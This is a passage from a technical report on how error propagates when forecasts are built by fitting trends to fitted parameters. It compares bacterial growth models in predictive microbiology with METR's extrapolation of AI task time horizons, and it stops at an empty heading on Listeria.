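# How uncertainty compounds when forecasts extrapolate fitted trend parameters

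## Forecasts built on fitted parameters

Many quantitative forecasts come from fitting a curve to the parameters of earlier curve fits. A researcher first sorts raw data into groups and fits a curve to each group, which summarizes the group in a few parameters. The researcher then treats one of those parameters as if it were a measurement and fits a second curve to its values across the groups. Finally, the researcher extends the second curve beyond its points, or reads it between them, to estimate a value where no data exist, such as at an untested temperature or on a future date.

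Food scientists in predictive microbiology have worked this way for decades to predict how fast bacteria multiply in food. People who forecast AI progress now do the same to estimate when AI systems will manage longer and harder work. In this report, the *first fit* is the curve for a single group, and the *second fit* is the curve through the resulting parameters. Microbiologists call these the "primary model" and "secondary model". *Two-step fitting* means doing the first fits and then the second, usually passing on only the best estimate from each first fit. *One-step fitting* means estimating the parameters of both curves together, directly from the raw data.

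### Bacteria on mushrooms, AI models on software tasks

Tarlak, Ozdemir and Melikoglu measured the growth of *Pseudomonas*, a group of bacteria that spoils food, on button mushrooms at 4, 12, 20 and 28 °C. Muñoz del Río, Casero-Alonso and Amo-Salas (2025) use this experiment as their standard case in *A study on the optimal design of isothermal experiments in predictive microbiology*. On a logarithmic scale, the counts at each temperature follow an S shape, with a lag while the cells adjust, a steep stretch of exponential growth, and then a plateau. The first fit puts an S-shaped curve through the counts, and the steep stretch of that curve gives the maximum growth rate. The rates at the four temperatures are 0.043, 0.091, 0.134 and 0.202 per hour.

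The second fit is a straight line through the square roots of those rates, √μ = 0.0099 × (T + 17.5), where μ is the rate per hour and T is the temperature in °C. At 16 °C, which had no counts, the line gives √μ = 0.33, or a growth rate of about 0.11 per hour.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) took the same three steps with AI models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Working at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, they assembled 170 software and research tasks that take a skilled human from a second to 30 hours, and timed people on most of them. The raw data are the passes and failures of each AI model, which attempted each task about eight times. They first fitted a curve for each model, showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's *time horizon*, which is 2 seconds for GPT-2,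 from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, from 2025.

For the second fit, Kwa and colleagues drew a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release date. The slope corresponds to a doubling every 207 days. They extended the line, which reaches a horizon of 167 hours, roughly a month of human work, in mid-2029.

Growth rates and time horizons are calculated rather than observed directly, and each has its own margin of error. Plain two-step fitting discards these margins, which Muñoz del Río and colleagues regard as a significant statistical problem. If two laboratories arrive at the same four growth rates, one from careful and plentiful counts and the other from a handful of poor ones, their second fits will be identical, although the first laboratory has far better reason to trust its line.

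### The statistical terms

The *standard error* of an estimate is its estimated standard deviation over repeated samples of data. If a laboratory repeated the 4 °C experiment many times and the growth rates had a standard deviation of 0.007 per hour, a good standard error from any single run should be close to 0.007. However, Rockaya and Baranyi (2025), in *Variability of growth parameter estimates*, point out that the standard error is itself estimated from the same data, so badly chosen sampling times or a fragile fitting algorithm can make it unrealistic even when the curve describes the biology well.

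*Bias* is the gap between the average of such repeated estimates and the true value. For example, fitting a straight line to a whole growth curve, including the lag and plateau, underestimates the maximum growth rate. More data shrink the standard error but do not remove this kind of bias. *On the use of in-silico simulations to support experimental design* calls an estimate without bias accurate and an estimate with little spread precise. An estimate can easily have one of these properties without the other.

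*Covariance* measures how much the errors in two estimates vary together. If the line fitted to the mushroom data is too steep, it also tends to reach zero growth at too warm a temperature, so the errors in its slope and zero point have a positive covariance. Estimates from separate first fits can also have covariance, as they do for AI time horizons.

A *confidence interval* is a range for a parameter, or for the fitted trend itself, built so that it contains the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. Kwa and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time. According to Rockaya and Baranyi, most studies of microbial growth calculate the interval as the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. This assumes that the errors are roughly normally distributed, which is often untrue for curves that are not linear in their parameters.

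A *prediction interval* is a range for a single future observation. The average growth rate at 16 °C may be known quite closely, but the next batch of mushrooms can differ from that average because it has its own microbes and history. A prediction interval accounts for this variation, so it is wider than the confidence interval for the average. Both look like a shaded band around a line on a chart, so it's worth checking which one is shown.

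### Where error enters

Between the raw data and the forecast, error can get in at six places.

1. The raw data are noisy. Colony counts scatter around the true concentration of bacteria, and an AI model that passes a task on one run may fail it on the next.
2. The first curve may have the wrong form. METR's success curves fit fairly well, but success rates jump between tasks of under a minute and tasks of over a minute, which come from different collections, and a smooth curve can't reproduce a jump.
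3. Several first fits may share an error. If METR happens to pick tasks that AI models find easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long. Microbiologists have a version of this problem in laboratory growth media: the review *Advancements in Predictive Microbiology* connects them with models that predict faster growth than real food shows.
4. The groups differ among themselves. Two strains of a bacterium can grow at different rates at the same temperature, and two AI models released in the same month can have different horizons. Perfect first fits would still leave the points scattered around the second curve.
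5. The second curve may have the wrong form. The square-root line holds only below the temperature at which the bacteria grow best; above it, real growth slows while the line keeps climbing. In the AI data, o3 sits above the long-run line by more than chance easily explains (p = 0.006), which may mean that progress from 2024 on was faster than one straight line from 2019 allows.
6. The process may change after the data end. Kwa and colleagues expect that training models to act as agents, and later the automation of AI research, would more likely speed the trend up, and that the scaling of computing power could slow it down.

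An error shared by all the measurements affects a trend less than its size suggests. If every METR horizon were ten times too long, the slope would stay the same and the forecast date would slip by a little under two years, the time the trend needs for a tenfold rise (3.3 doublings of 207 days each). This is why, despite the wide error bars on each model's horizon, Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the slope than in any single horizon.

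Other papers classify the sources of error differently. *The use of predictive models to optimize risk of decisions* lists three sources of prediction error: biological and environmental variability, uncertain observations, and inaccurate models or assumptions. Rockaya and Baranyi use two categories, "wet" for what happens in the organism and the laboratory and "dry" for data processing and arithmetic. Akkermans, Nimmegeers and Van Impe (2018), in *A tutorial on uncertainty propagation techniques for predictive microbiology models*, separate uncertainty, meaning how precisely a quantity is known, from variability, meaning how much it varies in nature. The distinction is useful because extra measurements reduce uncertainty but can only improve the description of variability.

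The interval published with a forecast may not cover all six places. For the date of a one-month horizon, Kwa and colleagues perturbed their data 10,000 times for each of several sources of noise. They drew new samples of tasks, runs and models, varied the settings of the first fit, and multiplied the human task times by random factors. They report an 80% interval about two years wide. Resampling tasks captures some of the shared error, namely the luck of which tasks landed in the collection. It can't capture any difference between the whole collection and real software work, and no resampling of past data can capture a later change in the trend. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to these two omissions, so the two-year width is best read as a minimum.

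Akkermans and colleagues give a similar warning about the confidence bounds that microbiologists compute with the usual linear approximation. They expect the true uncertainty to be larger, partly because the calculated parameter variance is only a lower bound and partly because the models oversimplify the biology.

### Temperature and the calendar

The two cases differ at the third step, because people mostly use temperature models within the tested range, whereas a forecast over calendar time always goes beyond it.

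In principle, microbiologists are strict about extrapolation. Baranyi, Ross and colleagues argue in *Effects of parameterization on the performance of empirical models* that a model based only on fitted data should be used only within its interpolation region, where measurements were made. With several variables, that region can be unexpectedly small. If all the warm experiments used neutral food and all the acidic ones were cold, food that is both warm and acidic lies outside it, even though the experiments covered each value separately. ComBase, one of the most used prediction tools in the field, defines this region as the smallest convex shape that contains all the tested combinations, and its documentation advises against predictions outside it.

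Researchers can test a prediction inside the fitted range by running another experiment. *Evaluation of Models Describing the Growth of Nalidixic Acid-Resistant E. coli O157:H7* reports second fits for these bacteria on blanched spinach between 7 and 36 °C, followed by checks at 8.5, 13, 15 and 27 °C, which were not used in the fitting. With the new data included, the bias factor (a ratio of predicted to observed values, where 1 means no bias on average) was 1.01 for the lag time, 0.89 for the growth rate and 0.97 for the maximum density. The growth rate's bias factor was the furthest from 1, but it was still within the study's acceptable range of 0.7 to 1.15.

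METR's data cover about six years of model releases, and the forecast of a one-month horizon extends about four years past the last of them, to 2029, so it cannot be tested yet. The forecast also goes beyond the range of task lengths tested. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours, less than a fifth of the 167 hours in a one-month horizon, so they could not have measured such a horizon precisely even if a model that had one were already available.

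Temperature also affects bacteria directly, so 16 °C will have roughly the same effect next year as it did last year. An AI model's release date is only a proxy for computing power, training methods and research effort, which have all increased or improved over time. A trend line fitted to release dates stays accurate only as long as the combined effect of these factors keeps growing at the same rate.

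Microbiologists sometimes extrapolate beyond their data. The mushroom line reaches zero growth at −17.5 °C, which is 21.5 degrees below the coldest experiment. Muñoz del Río and colleagues call that figure a theoretical minimum, and it should probably be read as a constant that positions the line, not as a prediction about growth in freezers.

### Why people fit in two steps

Researchers use two-step fitting mostly because it's easy. Garre, Tsagkaropoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal strategies for estimating the parameters of the Baranyi-Ratkowsky model*, describe it as probably the most common approach in their field, and *Parameter estimations in predictive microbiology* (2018) attributes the preference to its simplicity. Each fit in the first step is small, with four parameters for a growth curve or two for one of METR's success curves. One-step fitting handles every group at once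 in a single nonlinear regression. Garre and colleagues note that this is mathematically more complex, though researchers generally consider it the sounder method.

Fitting in two steps also makes problems easier to see. A researcher can plot each first-step fit over its data to spot bad ones, then plot the fitted parameters and judge by eye whether a straight line is a sensible choice for the second fit. A spoiled batch shows up as a single point off the line, whereas in a joint fit it may shift every parameter slightly and is harder to find.

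Sometimes the raw data are also unavailable. A one-step fit requires the original counts, but journals publish growth rates far more readily, and a second fit needs only the rates. The availability of published rates contributed to the square-root line itself. *Modified Arrhenius Equation in Materials Science, Chemistry and Biology* recounts that Ratkowsky and colleagues, after whom microbiologists name the line, worked with growth rates of bacterial cultures that Johnson and colleagues had reported earlier.

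Working in two stages is convenient, but errors from the first stage can carry over into the second. Tarlak (2023), in *The Use of Predictive Microbiology for the Prediction of the Shelf Life*, lists this dependency first among the method's drawbacks. *Describing Uncertainty in Salmonella Thermal Inactivation Using Bayesian Statistical Modeling* observes that standard practice also tends to give every first-stage estimate the same weight, however well its curve matched the data. In the mushroom experiment, the growth rate had a margin of ±0.015 per hour at 20 °C and ±0.006 per hour at 12 °C, and the second fit used both rates without their margins.

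## How error in the first fit enters the second

Two-step fitting discards the margins of error on the first-fit estimates, but this often doesn't make its forecasts overconfident. If the first-fit errors are independent and about equal in size, they scatter the points around the second line, and the usual formula for the line's standard error accounts for that scatter. The formula becomes unreliable when the errors are much larger for some points than for others, or when they shift all the points together and so add no scatter.

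### Two levels of error

Let θᵢ be the true parameter of group i, for example the base-2 logarithm of an AI model's time horizon. Let yᵢ be the estimate of θᵢ from the first fit, and xᵢ the group's release date or temperature. Then:

yᵢ = θᵢ + uᵢ, where the first-fit error uᵢ has variance sᵢ²

θᵢ = a + b·xᵢ + eᵢ, where the scatter eᵢ has variance τ²

The standard error from the first fit estimates sᵢ. τ describes how far the groups would scatter around the line even with unlimited raw data. Lewis and Linzer (2005), in *Estimating Regression Models in Which the Dependent Variable Is Based on Estimates*, set out this model for political scientists, who often fit a regression in each country and then regress the coefficients on some feature of the countries. They assume that the first-fit errors average zero and are independent of one another and of the scatter.

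Putting the two lines together gives yᵢ = a + b·xᵢ + (eᵢ + uᵢ), so the second fit depends only on the sum of the two errors. Ordinary least squares, the standard method, chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is a weighted sum of the estimates:

b̂ = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)/Sxx and Sxx = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the average of the xᵢ. A point's weight grows with its distance from x̄, so an error at either end of the data moves the slope most, and an error at x̄ does not move it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to trace how a bad measurement on a small AI model affects a prediction about a large one.

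Substituting the model into the formula gives the error of the slope:

b̂ = b + Σ wᵢ(eᵢ + uᵢ), with variance Σ wᵢ²(τ² + sᵢ²)

If every sᵢ equals the same s, the variance simplifies to (τ² + s²)/Sxx. Statistical software can estimate this variance without knowing τ or s. It sums the squared residuals (the distances from the points to the fitted line), divides by the number of points minus two, and uses the result as the variance of a point around the line. With independent errors of equal size, that result averages exactly τ² + s². It already includes the first-fit error, so an analyst who adds s² again counts that error twice.

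### Seven AI models, half a year apart

Suppose a forecaster has time horizons for seven AI models, released at half-year intervals over three years. The true trend is three doublings a year, or one every four months. Each horizon's 95% range extends a factor of 2, or one doubling, in each direction, so s = 0.51 doublings (1.96 × 0.51 ≈ 1). This roughly matches the historical error bars on real horizons, which METR (2026) puts at about a factor of 2 in each direction in a January post on the limitations of its method. Let τ be 0.3 doublings, which puts a typical model about a fifth above or below the trend.

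The dates run from 0 to 3 years, so Sxx is 7, and the slope's standard error is

√(0.51² + 0.3²)/√7 = 0.59/2.65 = 0.22 doublings a year

Seven points give only a rough estimate of the scatter, so the 95% range extends 2.57 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. For a typical data set, the range for the slope is 2.4 to 3.6 doublings a year, or a doubling time of about 3.4 to 5.0 months. This range is correct even though the forecaster never used the error margins on the seven horizons. Counting s² twice would have raised the standard error to 0.30.

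With perfect first fits, the uncertainty would have been 0.3/√7, or 0.11, so first-fit error doubles it in this example. As Lewis and Linzer point out, no one-step method can estimate the trend more precisely than a second fit through the true parameters would, so 0.11 is the lower limit for any method of fitting. The possible gain from better first fits depends on the ratio of s² to τ². In one of their cases, on the popularity of leaders in 41 countries, survey error made up about 1% of the variance that the regression left unexplained, so better surveys would have barely improved the result.

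### Unequal precision

First fits are rarely equally precise. The newest AI models pass most of the tasks in METR's collection, so few tasks remain that can show where their success rate falls to 50%. METR (2026) reports that the upper confidence bound for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with the old task collection and 2.3 times with the larger one introduced in its January update.

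Unequal precision doesn't bias the slope from ordinary least squares, but it does make the usual formula for the standard error inaccurate. If the newest of the seven models has a range of a factor of 4 each way and the others keep their factor of 2, the slope's true standard error rises to 0.29, but the usual formula gives about 0.25. The formula spreads the extra noise evenly over all seven points, when it is all at the end of the line, where noise affects the slope most.

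The remedy is to give each point a weight in the second fit equal to one over its total variance:

weight = 1/(sᵢ² + τ²)

In the example with the uncertain newest model, this lowers the standard error from 0.29 to 0.26. Many researchers omit τ² from the formula and weight by 1/sᵢ² alone, which assumes that the groups would lie exactly on the line if the first fits were perfect. A model with an unusually precise horizon estimate, say s = 0.05, would then count about 100 times as much as a model with s = 0.51. With τ = 0.3 in the formula, it counts about four times as much, because scatter around the line limits how much even a perfectly measured model can reveal about the trend.

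Lewis and Linzer tested the methods on simulated data with 30 groups. In one setting, first-fit error made up 70% of the variance around the line, and the largest first-fit variance was on average about 200 times the smallest. Weighting by 1/sᵢ² did worse than no weighting, even though these conditions should favour it.

| Second fit | Actual error of the slope | Average reported standard error |
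|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.211 | 0.188 |
| Weights 1/sᵢ² | 0.228 | 0.158 |
| Weights 1/(sᵢ² + τ²) | 0.189 | 0.174 |

Across their simulations, weighting by 1/sᵢ² beat ordinary least squares only when first-fit error made up at least 80% to 90% of the variance.

The choice of weights can change whether a result is statistically significant. Lewis and Linzer fitted a curve in each of 41 countries to estimate how strongly people's view of the current economy affects their approval of the leader, then regressed the 41 coefficients on national wealth. Weighting by 1/sᵢ² gave a slope of −0.146 with a standard error of 0.070, which is significant by the usual test. Including τ² in the weights gave a slope of −0.098 with a standard error of 0.075, which is not significant.

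To estimate τ², the analyst first runs the second fit unweighted, then subtracts from its residual variance the part that first-fit error alone would produce. Lewis and Linzer credit this method to a 1974 paper by Hanushek. When the sᵢ are equal, the estimate is the residual variance minus s². In the seven-model example it averages 0.35 − 0.26 = 0.09, the correct value of τ². If the sᵢ are unreliable, Lewis and Linzer prefer ordinary least squares with robust standard errors, which allow for unequal scatter whatever its source. One version designed for small samples came within 2% of the actual error in the simulation above.

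A change of scale sometimes removes part of the difference in error between points. In the mushroom experiment, the growth rate's margin was 2.5 times as wide at 20 °C as at 12 °C. It is 2.1 times as wide after taking square roots, as the square-root line requires, and 1.7 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. Rockaya and Baranyi explain that logarithms help because counting errors produce a roughly constant relative error in the growth rate, which a logarithm turns into a constant absolute error. The margins still differ, so the points need weights. On the square-root scale, the point at 12 °C should get up to four times the weight of the point at 20 °C, and less than that if the temperatures have scatter of their own.

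### Too few groups

These calculations estimate the size of the errors from the residuals, and a few residuals give a poor estimate. In the seven-model example, with normally distributed errors, the reported standard error would fall between 0.09 and 0.36 in 95% of repeats, although the correct value is always 0.22. The wider multiplier of 2.57 compensates for this over many repeats, but a forecaster with only one data set can't tell whether its points happened to fall close to the line.

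Splitting the scatter into its two parts is harder still. In about 41% of repeats, the estimate of τ² from the seven residuals would be zero or less. Lewis and Linzer set negative estimates to zero, which restores the 1/sᵢ² weighting and its overconfidence. With so few groups, it is probably safer to take τ from a larger set of similar data, or to try several plausible values and see how much the answer changes.

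Fitting a line's two parameters to the four mushroom temperatures leaves two degrees of freedom. A 95% range therefore extends 4.3 standard errors each way, so the common practice of using two gives a range less than half as wide as it should be.

### When one-step fitting gives the same line

Part of the case for one-step fitting is that it weights the groups correctly without being told to. Take a first curve that is linear in a single parameter, such as the growth rate when the starting count is known and the cells grow exponentially from the start. For any proposed second line, the squared errors of all the raw data then split into two parts:

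total = (errors around the separate first fits) + Σ kᵢ(yᵢ − a − b·xᵢ)²

Here kᵢ is the amount of information in group i's data about its parameter, and it is proportional to 1/sᵢ². The first part doesn't depend on a or b, so a one-step fit that minimizes the total gives the same line as a second fit weighted by 1/sᵢ². If the laboratory also samples at the same times at every temperature, with the same counting error, all the kᵢ are equal, so one-step fitting and unweighted two-step fitting give the same line.

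*Parameter estimations in predictive microbiology* reports a compatible result for growth rates. It finds, through a derivation and a simulation, that the two-step method is valid only if the researcher transforms the rates correctly and follows one strict protocol in every experiment. The paper argues that this is reason enough to avoid the method.

One-step and two-step fits can produce the same line but different standard errors. A one-step fit with no term for scatter between groups assumes that this scatter, τ, is zero. In the seven-model example, it would give a standard error of 0.51/√7 = 0.19 when the true value is 0.22, so the simpler two-step procedure is more accurate here. A one-step model needs its own τ to avoid understating the error.

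When each first fit has several parameters, kᵢ becomes a matrix that also describes how their errors covary. It still drops out if the designs are identical and the second fit uses the same terms for every parameter. Otherwise, two-step fitting loses the information in the covariances.

Discarding the covariance matters most when a prediction recombines the parameters. The time bacteria need to reach a dangerous level is the lag plus the time spent growing. A first fit that overestimates the growth rate also tends to overestimate the lag, so the errors in the two times partly cancel. If each time has a standard error of 2 hours and their errors have a correlation of −0.8, the total has a standard error of 1.3 hours. Treating the errors as independent gives 2.8 hours, which makes the prediction interval too wide. For other combinations of parameters, discarding the covariance makes it too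 narrow. Rockaya and Baranyi note that analysts can reduce such correlations by rewriting the curve. For a straight line, measuring time from the average sampling time removes the correlation between slope and intercept.

### Bias from the first curve

The first-fit errors considered so far average zero, but the errors have a nonzero average when the fitted curve is not linear in its parameters or has the wrong form.

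Taking the logarithm of an estimated growth rate introduces a small downward bias. If the estimate has a relative error of 10%, its logarithm is too low by about 0.005 on average, which is negligible. At 40%, it is too low by about 0.08. The bias grows with the square of the error, so it is largest for the groups with the poorest data.

Fitting the wrong curve can cause errors even when the data contain no noise. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, studied a popular two-step method for deciding how large an AI model should be for a given computing budget. For each budget, researchers train models of several sizes and fit a parabola to their losses (a measure of prediction error). The lowest point of the parabola gives the best size for that budget. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the best size against the logarithm of the budget.

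The true loss curve is usually lopsided, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola falls slightly to one side of the real one. In noise-free simulations that used the same relative range of sizes at every budget, Czech and colleagues found that the parabola missed by the same factor each time, so the second line had exactly the right slope but the wrong height. The error in height was 4.1% with sizes from a sixteenth of the best size to 16 times it, and 0.3% with sizes from half to double.

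Real experiments are less regular. On published data from Meta's Llama 3 models, the recommended amount of training data at the largest budget was about 60% higher with the two-step method than with a one-step fit. The two recommendations nearly matched after Czech and colleagues removed poorly centred and nearly flat curves.

Lourie and colleagues describe a bias that changes with model size. To measure the best loss at each size, researchers try many training settings and keep the best result. That result can't be better than the true optimum, and small models are more sensitive to their settings. In their noise-free theory, 100 random trials leave an average gap of about 1% of the range of losses near the optimum when two settings effectively matter. When only one matters, as they found for larger models, the gap is about 0.02% of that range. Equal tuning effort at every size therefore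 makes small models look too weak and exaggerates how quickly loss improves with size.

### Shared error

These biases all move many points at once. An error shared by all the groups can include a constant, a tilt and a curved remainder, but only the curved remainder can show up in the residuals.

A constant error shared by all the models, such as every horizon being ten times too long, does not change the slope, but it makes the height of the line less certain. If half the variance s² in the seven-model example comes from such an error, the slope's standard error falls to 0.18, which the usual formula reports correctly. The formula also gives a standard error of 0.18 for the height of the line at its midpoint, but the correct value is 0.40.

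METR (2026) explains in a March post on its modelling assumptions that it calculates each AI model's confidence interval separately. The intervals therefore don't show how much of the models' error is shared. METR's January post says that the models' results are correlated, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

An error that tilts the trend is far more dangerous. If we add an error to the original seven models that grows linearly from zero at the oldest to one doubling at the newest, the slope rises by a third of a doubling a year to 3.33, and the estimated doubling time falls from 4 months to 3.6. The residuals don't change, because the fitted line absorbs the whole error. The standard error therefore remains 0.22, and no plot or test of the residuals could reveal the problem. The nominal 95% interval now contains the true slope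 in about 77% of repeats.

METR found this kind of tilt in its own work. A mistaken setting in its first fits had made every success curve too shallow, which tended to lower the estimated horizons of weak AI models and raise those of strong ones. METR corrected the setting in March 2026, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

A tilt matters less when the trend covers more doublings. In the example, which spans nine true doublings, one doubling of error distorts the slope by a ninth. In a single year with three doublings, it would distort the slope by a third. METR says in its January post that errors in the human task times should barely affect the long-run trend but could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longest tasks lack measured human times. In the larger collection, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks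 of eight hours or more.

### Generated regressors

Economists have studied a related problem in which the estimates are on the horizontal axis. For example, a researcher who wants to know how inflation expectations affect wages, but has no data on expectations, may estimate them from another fitted model. Economists call the estimated variable a generated regressor. In *‘Metrics Monday*, Bellemare calls a 1984 paper by Pagan the classic treatment.

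All the filled-in values come from the same few fitted parameters, so an error in those parameters affects every value together. Murphy and Topel (2002), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, a reprint of their 1985 article, show that the usual tests in the second step are therefore biased even in large samples. More observations in the second step don't repair the first. They give a correction, which takes a simple form when the two steps use separate data:

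corrected variance = usual variance + d² × (variance of the first-step parameter)

Here d is the change in the second-step estimate when the first-step parameter changes by one unit. Bellemare describes a common alternative, bootstrapping both steps together.

Murphy and Topel developed their arithmetic for regressors, but it also works for a shared error on the vertical axis if the forecaster can say how large that error might be. Suppose the size of the tilt in the seven-model example has a standard deviation of half a doubling at the newest model. Here d is one third, so the tilt adds (1/3)² × 0.5² = 0.028 to the slope's variance of 0.050, and the slope's standard error rises from 0.22 to 0.28. The forecaster has to supply the half doubling from outside knowledge, because the residuals contain no information about it.

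If each value on the horizontal axis has its own independent error instead, the fitted slope shrinks towards zero. Sullivan (2001), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, studied this problem for values whose precision differs, such as averages from samples of different sizes. Under the simplest assumptions, an error variance a quarter as large as the variance of the true values would reduce a slope of 3 to 2.4. This has little effect on METR's line or the mushroom line, because release dates and incubator temperatures are known almost exactly. It matters when a forecaster uses one fitted score to predict another.

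## One-step and two-step fitting in studies of microbial growth

Growth experiments rarely meet the conditions under which one-step and two-step fitting give the same line, because growth curves bend and cold experiments are much slower than warm ones. When microbiologists have compared the two methods on simulated and real data, one-step fitting has usually given more precise parameters and more believable standard errors, although part of its reported advantage comes from how the comparisons were designed.

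### The Baranyi curve and the square-root line

Baranyi and Roberts published one of the most popular growth curves in 1994. Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of the bacterial concentration at time t. Its slope is the growth rate at that moment:

dy/dt = μₘₐₓ × q/(1 + q) × (1 − exp(y − yₘₐₓ))

Here μₘₐₓ is the maximum growth rate in the given conditions. The factor q/(1 + q) slows growth at the start, where q represents the amount of a substance, such as a new enzyme, that the cells must make before they can grow at full speed in new surroundings. As q increases exponentially from its starting value q₀, the factor rises towards 1. The last factor slows growth at the end, as y approaches its ceiling yₘₐₓ, the logarithm of the highest concentration that the food can support.

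Rockaya and Baranyi give the solved form, which is the curve that researchers fit to counts:

y(t) = y₀ + μₘₐₓA(t) − ln[1 + (exp(μₘₐₓA(t)) − 1)/exp(yₘₐₓ − y₀)]

A(t) = t − λ + (1/μₘₐₓ) × ln[1 − exp(−μₘₐₓt) + exp(−μₘₐₓ(t − λ))]

Here y₀ is the logarithm of the starting count and λ is the lag. A(t) is an adjusted time that starts at zero, hardly increases during the lag, and then stays λ hours behind real time. Each first fit therefore has four parameters: y₀, λ, μₘₐₓ and yₘₐₓ.

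The second fit is the Ratkowsky square-root line:

√μₘₐₓ = b(T − Tₘᵢₙ)

T is the temperature, b is the slope, and Tₘᵢₙ is the temperature at which the line reaches zero growth. If b is 0.04 and Tₘᵢₙ is 5 °C, bacteria at 15 °C grow at (0.04 × 10)² = 0.16 per hour. At 25 °C, twice as far above Tₘᵢₙ, they grow four times as fast.

The lag also depends on temperature. Researchers conventionally fit it with a separate line, but the Baranyi model already links it to the growth rate through the equation λ × μₘₐₓ = ln(1 + 1/q₀). Microbiologists call this product the "work to be done" during the lag, and Rockaya and Baranyi report that it doesn't vary with temperature in the normal growth range. If q₀ is the same at every temperature, a single extra parameter, which Garre and colleagues call C₀, describes all the lags.

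For their one-step fit, they replaced μₘₐₓ in the growth curve with b²(T − Tₘᵢₙ)², and λ with ln(1 + 1/C₀) divided by the same expression. They also assumed the same starting count and ceiling at all temperatures. This leaves five parameters for the whole experiment, whereas a two-step analysis of six temperatures estimates 24 in its first step alone.

### Why Tₘᵢₙ is hard to estimate

Tₘᵢₙ usually lies well below the coldest experiment. For an ordinary least-squares line,

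Tₘᵢₙ = T̄ − (average of √μₘₐₓ)/b

where T̄ is the average temperature of the experiments. In the mushroom data, T̄ is 16 °C, the average square root is 0.331 and b is 0.00988, so Tₘᵢₙ is 16 − 33.5 = −17.5 °C. The 33.5 degrees act as a lever: every 1% error in the slope moves Tₘᵢₙ by about a third of a degree.

The four mushroom points lie close to their line, but the usual formulas give standard errors of about 5% for b and 1.7 °C for Tₘᵢₙ. With only two degrees of freedom, the 95% confidence interval for Tₘᵢₙ runs from about −27 to −11 °C. It extends further on the cold side because a shallow line must be extended much further to reach zero.

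Suppose the laboratory had measured a rate of 0.050 per hour at 4 °C instead of 0.043. Tₘᵢₙ would drop by 2.6 degrees, to −20.1 °C, but the predicted growth rate at 16 °C would rise by only 2.5%, because the errors in b and Tₘᵢₙ largely cancel within the tested range. At 0 °C, four degrees below the coldest experiment, the predicted rate would rise by 17%. An error in Tₘᵢₙ therefore has little effect on predictions in the middle of the data but a larger one at the low temperatures where food companies keep their products.

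Experiments near the growth limit reduce the extrapolation needed to estimate Tₘᵢₙ, but they are very slow. Garre and colleagues calculated the most informative set of experiments for a bacterium with a Tₘᵢₙ of 5 °C. Half were at 37 °C and took 20 hours, and the other half were at 6 °C and took 20,000 hours, or more than two years. Compared with evenly spread temperatures, this design cut the standard error by 26% for b and 23% for Tₘᵢₙ. Adding more temperatures in the middle of an evenly spread design hardly improved the estimate of Tₘᵢₙ.

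When Garre and colleagues added a penalty for long experiments, the calculated design had more of the work at 37 °C and stopped the 6 °C experiment before the plateau, nearly halving its duration. A one-step fit doesn't need the cold experiment to reach the ceiling because the warm ones already determine it. This saving depends on the ceiling being the same at every temperature, which Garre and colleagues call a necessary simplification.

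### A thousand simulated experiments

Garre and colleagues tested the fitting methods on simulated data, for which they knew the true parameters. They set b to 0.04, Tₘᵢₙ to 5 °C and C₀ to 10⁻⁴, with counts rising from 10² to 10⁸ per gram. For each temperature they calculated the ideal curve, then added normally distributed noise to the logarithm of every count. They simulated 1,000 experiments for each number of temperatures and analysed the same data with each method. Experienced growth modellers from other institutions couldn't tell the simulated data from real data.

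The estimates of b varied 44% less from one simulated experiment to the next with one-step fitting than with two-step fitting. The reduction was 85% for log C₀ and 96% for Tₘᵢₙ. The estimates of the starting and maximum counts did not improve, which makes sense because they belong to the first fit and don't depend on the temperature relation.

The 96% reduction is suspiciously large. If a standard deviation falls with the square root of the amount of data, a 44% reduction is equivalent to having about three times as much data, and a 96% reduction to having about 600 times as much. In some of the two-step analyses, a bad first fit at a low temperature probably put the Tₘᵢₙ estimate far from the true value, since ordinary noise is unlikely to explain so large a gain. Even with one-step fitting, the spread of the Tₘᵢₙ estimates was erratic, which Garre and colleagues attribute to poor convergence.

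The simulation's design also favoured the one-step method. It added noise only to the counts, so the underlying growth rate at every temperature lay exactly on the true square-root line and the scatter between groups, τ, was zero. The one-step fit used the same equations that had generated the data, including the link between lag and growth rate. Garre and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on those equations and still needs independent experimental support.

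Garre and colleagues also checked whether the standard error from a single analysis matched the actual spread over the 1,000 experiments. The two matched in one-step fitting for every parameter except Tₘᵢₙ. In two-step fitting, the standard error was far off and stayed roughly constant as the number of temperatures increased, even though the actual spread fell. They conclude that researchers should generally not use the standard errors from a two-step fit to measure uncertainty.

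They blame this mostly on the second fit's ignorance of the first-fit errors. That can't be the whole explanation, because the usual formula already picks up independent first-fit errors. The small number of temperatures, which they also mention, probably matters a great deal. Their comparison used the median reported standard error, and with few points the median is too low even when the estimated variance is right on average. For a straight line through evenly spaced temperatures, with equal and normally distributed errors, the values are:

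| Number of temperatures | True standard error of the slope | Median reported standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 67 |
| 4 | 95 | 79 |
| 6 | 85 | 77 |
| 10 | 70 | 67 |

All values are percentages of the true standard error with three temperatures, and the temperature range is the same throughout. The true error is 30% lower with ten temperatures than with three, but the median reported error is the same. With three temperatures, a typical laboratory would report an error a third too small. With ten, the reported error would be only about 4% too small, so a two-step standard error can be reasonable if the first fits are about equally precise.

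### *Listeria* in broth, meat and poultry

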